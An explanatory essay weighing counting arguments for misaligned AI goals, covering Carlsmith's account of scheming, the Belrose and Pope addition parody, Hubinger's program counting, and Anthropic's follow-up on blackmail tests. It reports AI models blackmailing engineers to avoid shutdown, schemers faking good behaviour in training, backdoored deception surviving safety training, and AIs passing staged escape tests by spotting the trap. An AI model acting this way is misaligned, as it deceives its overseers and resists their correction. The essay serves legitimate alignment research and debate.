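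*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Reaching the end had earned the same rewards as getting the coin, so either goal fitted the training. Placing the coin at random from the start would have distinguished the two goals. Harms accepts that varied training can help, but doubts that trainers can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet.

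Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but didn't make most of us want as many children as possible. In an informal online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes put into each of a million children, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 51% said yes, and only 30% did at a price of $10,000. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample.

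These examples support uncertainty about an AI's goals. The book's conclusion is much stronger, that those goals are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* compares this confidence to knowing that you won't win a lottery. Because few of the possible goals are ones we want, uncertainty about which goals an AI will have can support a confident forecast that they won't match ours. This assumes that training doesn't favour the goals we want over the others that fit, and critics dispute that assumption.

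Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the case is not based on evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work with AI. They object that the chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals spends about 800 words on a dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 on a fictional company, but cites almost no research on real AIs. They add that millions of people use AI every day and have rarely found it plotting to kill everyone.

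They also parody the reasoning about goals. One could say that most possible goals for sharing home-made cookies are not generous, but nobody concludes that a coworker's cookies are poisoned. The parody works because we already know a lot about coworkers. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that we know as much about AIs. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they argue that there are many ways for an AI to look friendly without valuing friendliness, and that an AI can know an action is harmful without caring.

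One defender answered Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. Harms makes a similar point in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, saying that inconclusive evidence is a problem with the evidence and not with the idea. It's true that a forecast about superintelligence can be right even if it can't be tested on today's AIs. But the forecast then depends on its premises, including that friendly goals are a tiny share of the goals that fit training, which nobody has measured.

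Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence in their online material, including an AI that used blackmail in a test and another that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are human rather than alien. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, responds by citing GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is much harder to explain as imitation of ordinary people. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, since ordinary humans have supported genocide.

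Bad behaviour that survives training is more informative than good behaviour that training rewarded, so the defenders can reasonably give these cases more weight than millions of polite conversations. The cases show that training is imperfect. But an obsession with spirals is a quirk in an AI that mostly does what its makers intended, and we can't infer from it what share of the goals compatible with training would be disastrous in a much more powerful AI.

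## The objection that counting goals requires a measure

Saying what share of possible goals would be disastrous requires choosing a measure. Bertrand's paradox shows how much can depend on that choice. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the random chord is chosen.

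One way to draw a random chord is to join two random points on the circle. If a corner of the triangle sits on the first point, the chord is longer than a side only when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3. Another way is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is then longer than a side when the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2. A third way is to pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is then longer than a side when the point falls inside a smaller circle with the same center, half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4. Each method gives equal weight to its own possibilities, so "at random" could mean any of the three.

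A LessWrong discussion in May 2026 applied the paradox to AI. A goal is a simplified description of a very complicated network, so giving equal weight to every goal one can describe may be very different from giving equal weight to every network one could build. One participant answered that this hardly matters. They argued that some of the possible settings of an enormous network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, would give a superintelligence, but very few of those would be friendly, and one could raise their share only by putting very specific information into the measure. Someone replied that most DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would presumably not give it legs either, yet natural selection has made legs common among such creatures.

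Bertrand's paradox alone doesn't refute the claim about goals. Its answers of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 are all far above one in a million, and a conclusion that holds on every plausible measure doesn't require a unique one. But training does add very specific information to the measure, since a language model learns from an enormous amount of human-written text.

### Nobody draws an AI at random

Critics of Yudkowsky made a version of this point well before modern language models. One LessWrong commenter said the best argument Yudkowsky's institute had was that a random mind would be unfriendly, and dismissed it because engineers don't pick minds at random. Others replied that this had never been the main argument. They said nobody had worked out which ethics to give an AI, so even a carefully designed one would probably turn out badly.

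In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the claim about possible minds to the creationist argument that working proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Creationists calculate the chance of assembling a protein all at once, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. AI developers also start from existing material, such as human data and earlier AI systems. The nearest thing to a random mind is an untrained network, which produces nothing useful.

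This is a good objection to any argument that relies only on the size of mind design space, but it doesn't show that small steps lead somewhere safe. Gyges grants that some training objectives, such as pure mathematics, contain little about human values, and that some values about humans are bad for humans. The objection is also weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which makes an argument about the goals that fit an AI's training.

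### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also counts only AIs that do well in training. He asks how likely they are to be scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after its current task, and expect good performance now to bring power to itself or other AIs.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It might do well because it wants the coins, or the reward, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. These are all fairly specific goals. But an AI that wants to fill the future with paperclips might collect coins too, so that its developers leave its goals alone until it has more power. An AI that wants staples or happiness might do the same. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that do well, so training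 will probably produce a schemer, according to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on that last step, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the individual AIs. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in the area for every Mexican one, but we can't infer much from that if Bob prefers Mexican food.

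He is persuaded by the "hazy" version of the counting argument, which holds that many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody has a strong account of why training avoids them all. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, pursues goals coherently and has learned long real-world tasks by standard methods. He says this is a gut estimate.

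### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with an argument of the same form and a false conclusion. Their example is a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. If a function is any table that assigns a sum to each pair, the number of functions that fit all 992 examples is

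19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

a number with about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get about one new problem in 19,999 right, and the share that would get more than half right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. By the logic of the strict counting argument, the network should therefore memorise its examples and fail on everything else. In fact, such networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

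Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, showed this by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though there were bad networks close by. Training must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

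Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another, and which they think is invalid in general. They also consider a weaker version, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that applies only to the facts that explain the others. If an AI had a separate part that held its goal, the goal would explain its behaviour, so one could give every goal equal probability without doing the same for every behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that a goal is only a convenient description of how an AI behaves, and that developers usually get better networks by training them as a whole than by assembling them from separate parts. But some humans scheme without having a neatly separate part for goals, so the lack of one doesn't rule out scheming in an AI.

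Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. A probability of one in a thousand requires evidence that scheming is rare. Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think it is. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that scheming needs chains of reasoning that are hard to fit into a network, though this matters less for an AI that can reason at length in writing. Carlsmith, however, observes that politicians and job candidates often hide their motives to get what they want, which is a reason to take scheming seriously that doesn't depend on counting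 goals.

### What to count

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that the parody is wrong to count functions, because a function is only a table of answers. He argued for counting the programs, or the parameter settings of a network, that could produce those answers.

Suppose, for example, that every program is 1,000 bits long. If a program that adds correctly needs 100 of those bits, the other 900 can be anything, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ such programs. If memorising the training examples takes 600 bits, only 400 are left to determine the answers to all other problems, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ programs that memorise. The programs that add outnumber the programs that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

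This answers the parody, but the case for scheming would need its own count. Hubinger accepted that we don't yet understand the parameter settings of networks well enough to count them. Belrose objected that a count of programs can't replace a count of parameter settings, because training adjusts a network of fixed size rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She added that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantive assumption about what is likely, not indifference.

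Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from indifference about each bit. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a program that needs 100 particular bits has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, and one that needs 600 has 1/2⁶⁰⁰. This is correct, but the number of bits a program needs depends on the programming language. Choosing a language is like choosing between endpoints and midpoints in Bertrand's paradox, and someone still has to show that the resulting weighting resembles the inductive bias of real training.

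Zack M. Davis, who had praised the parody in a review on LessWrong, asked why the number of complicated goals should matter if training favours simple ones. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". If the last word of "the goal is helpfulness" is left open, the result is shorter and covers a long list of specifications instead of one. An AI built from the unfinished version would get its goal from whatever happened to be in the next part of its memory. Byrnes argued that any sensible measure over strings of bits gives a short specification more weight, because the remaining bits are free to vary.

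Byrnes also pointed out that a network which has only memorised its training examples gives wrong answers to new arithmetic problems, while a capable schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers for as long as that served its goal. Davis lowered his rating of the essay from +9 to +1 in response. Byrnes conceded that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if an AI isn't capable of this kind of scheming.

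Another commenter defended the conclusion without committing to one measure, arguing that AIs end up caring about something other than human values on every measure that seems reasonable. Belrose has asked how anyone could put a non-arbitrary measure on the space of minds, and has suggested that AIs trained on similar data might converge on similar values, as separate species sometimes evolve similar traits.

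Davis asked what the counting still added to the argument. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong. He also returned to the game-playing AI that ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. The researchers fixed it by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes. A huge number of strange rules would have fitted those episodes too, but the AI learned to go for the coin. Similarly, AI assistants trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. Davis said that "many goals fit the training" can't be a general reason to expect the wrong one, though none of this makes alignment easy.

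Davis is right about that, and his examples are a serious problem for anyone who treats all the goals that fit as equally likely. They are weaker evidence about scheming. We can watch the game-playing AI collect coins, so we know it learned to do so, but a schemer might look just as successful.

### A hundred halvings

Even if schemers far outnumber non-schemers, training may be powerful enough to overcome the difference. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about 10³⁰. If each update to the network halves the number of schemer-like goals still in play and leaves the rest alone, the ratio after *k* updates is

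2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 2ᵏ.

If each update halves the number of schemer-like goals, it supplies one bit of selection, so 100 updates supply the 100 bits needed to make schemer-like and non-schemer goals equally common. After 110, there are about a thousand non-schemer goals for every schemer-like one. As Carlsmith understands it, training a very large model may involve more than a million updates. Even if each removed only 0.01% of the schemer-like goals, about 693,000 would be enough to make the two kinds equally common.

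This assumes the updates push against scheming. If schemers and non-schemers do equally well, each update removes the same share of both, and the ratio stays at 2¹⁰⁰ to one however long training lasts. If schemers do slightly better, training makes them more common.

Carlsmith tries to estimate whether training favours schemers. He imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If it needs at least ten to work out that it should play along with its training, scheming uses about 0.1% of its computation. A schemer could have a simpler goal, but he reckons that this would save at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. He therefore guesses that training mildly disfavours schemers, though both effects may be too small to matter. His figures are rough, and an AI that could remember its decision to play along wouldn't have to work it out every time.

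Timing also matters. Before an AI understands that it is in training, it has no reason to fake anything, so training penalises a long-term goal whenever the goal lowers the AI's reward. Carlsmith sees this period as a chance to remove such goals. But an AI that acquired a long-term goal and then came to understand its situation might keep the goal, even if the same training would have favoured a non-schemer from the start.

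### The behaviour that training has produced

Researchers can also look at how AIs turn out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up earlier tests in which AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's post about the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, with no blackmail.

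According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a newsletter summary, the bad behaviour apparently came from the model's initial training on text rather than from rewarding the wrong thing, and later training on ordinary chats hadn't corrected it because those chats didn't cover an AI acting with tools. This supports Gyges's claim that AIs inherit a great deal from human data, although in this case the inherited behaviour included blackmail.

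Kutasov and colleagues then compared different kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

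The training on advice carried over to such different situations in the way the researchers wanted, which would have been very unlikely if all the behaviours that fit the data were equally likely. But the training on test-like cases had the result Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, with good performance on the kind of cases used in training and little improvement elsewhere. The result depended heavily on the choice of examples, so developers can change which of the behaviours that fit the data are likely, and no fixed count of goals can take that into account.

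It is much harder to say what these results imply for far more capable AIs. Carlsmith notes that we most want to know how an AI would behave if it could really escape or seize control, but nobody can safely run that test. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but a sufficiently clever AI might pass only because it recognises the trap. He suggests studying the ingredients of scheming separately in today's models, such as understanding that they are in training and forming goals that extend beyond the current task.

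Hubinger and his colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. This removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, which is a reason not to count on later training to fix a schemer. But as critics pointed out, the researchers had put the deception there themselves, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training would produce it.
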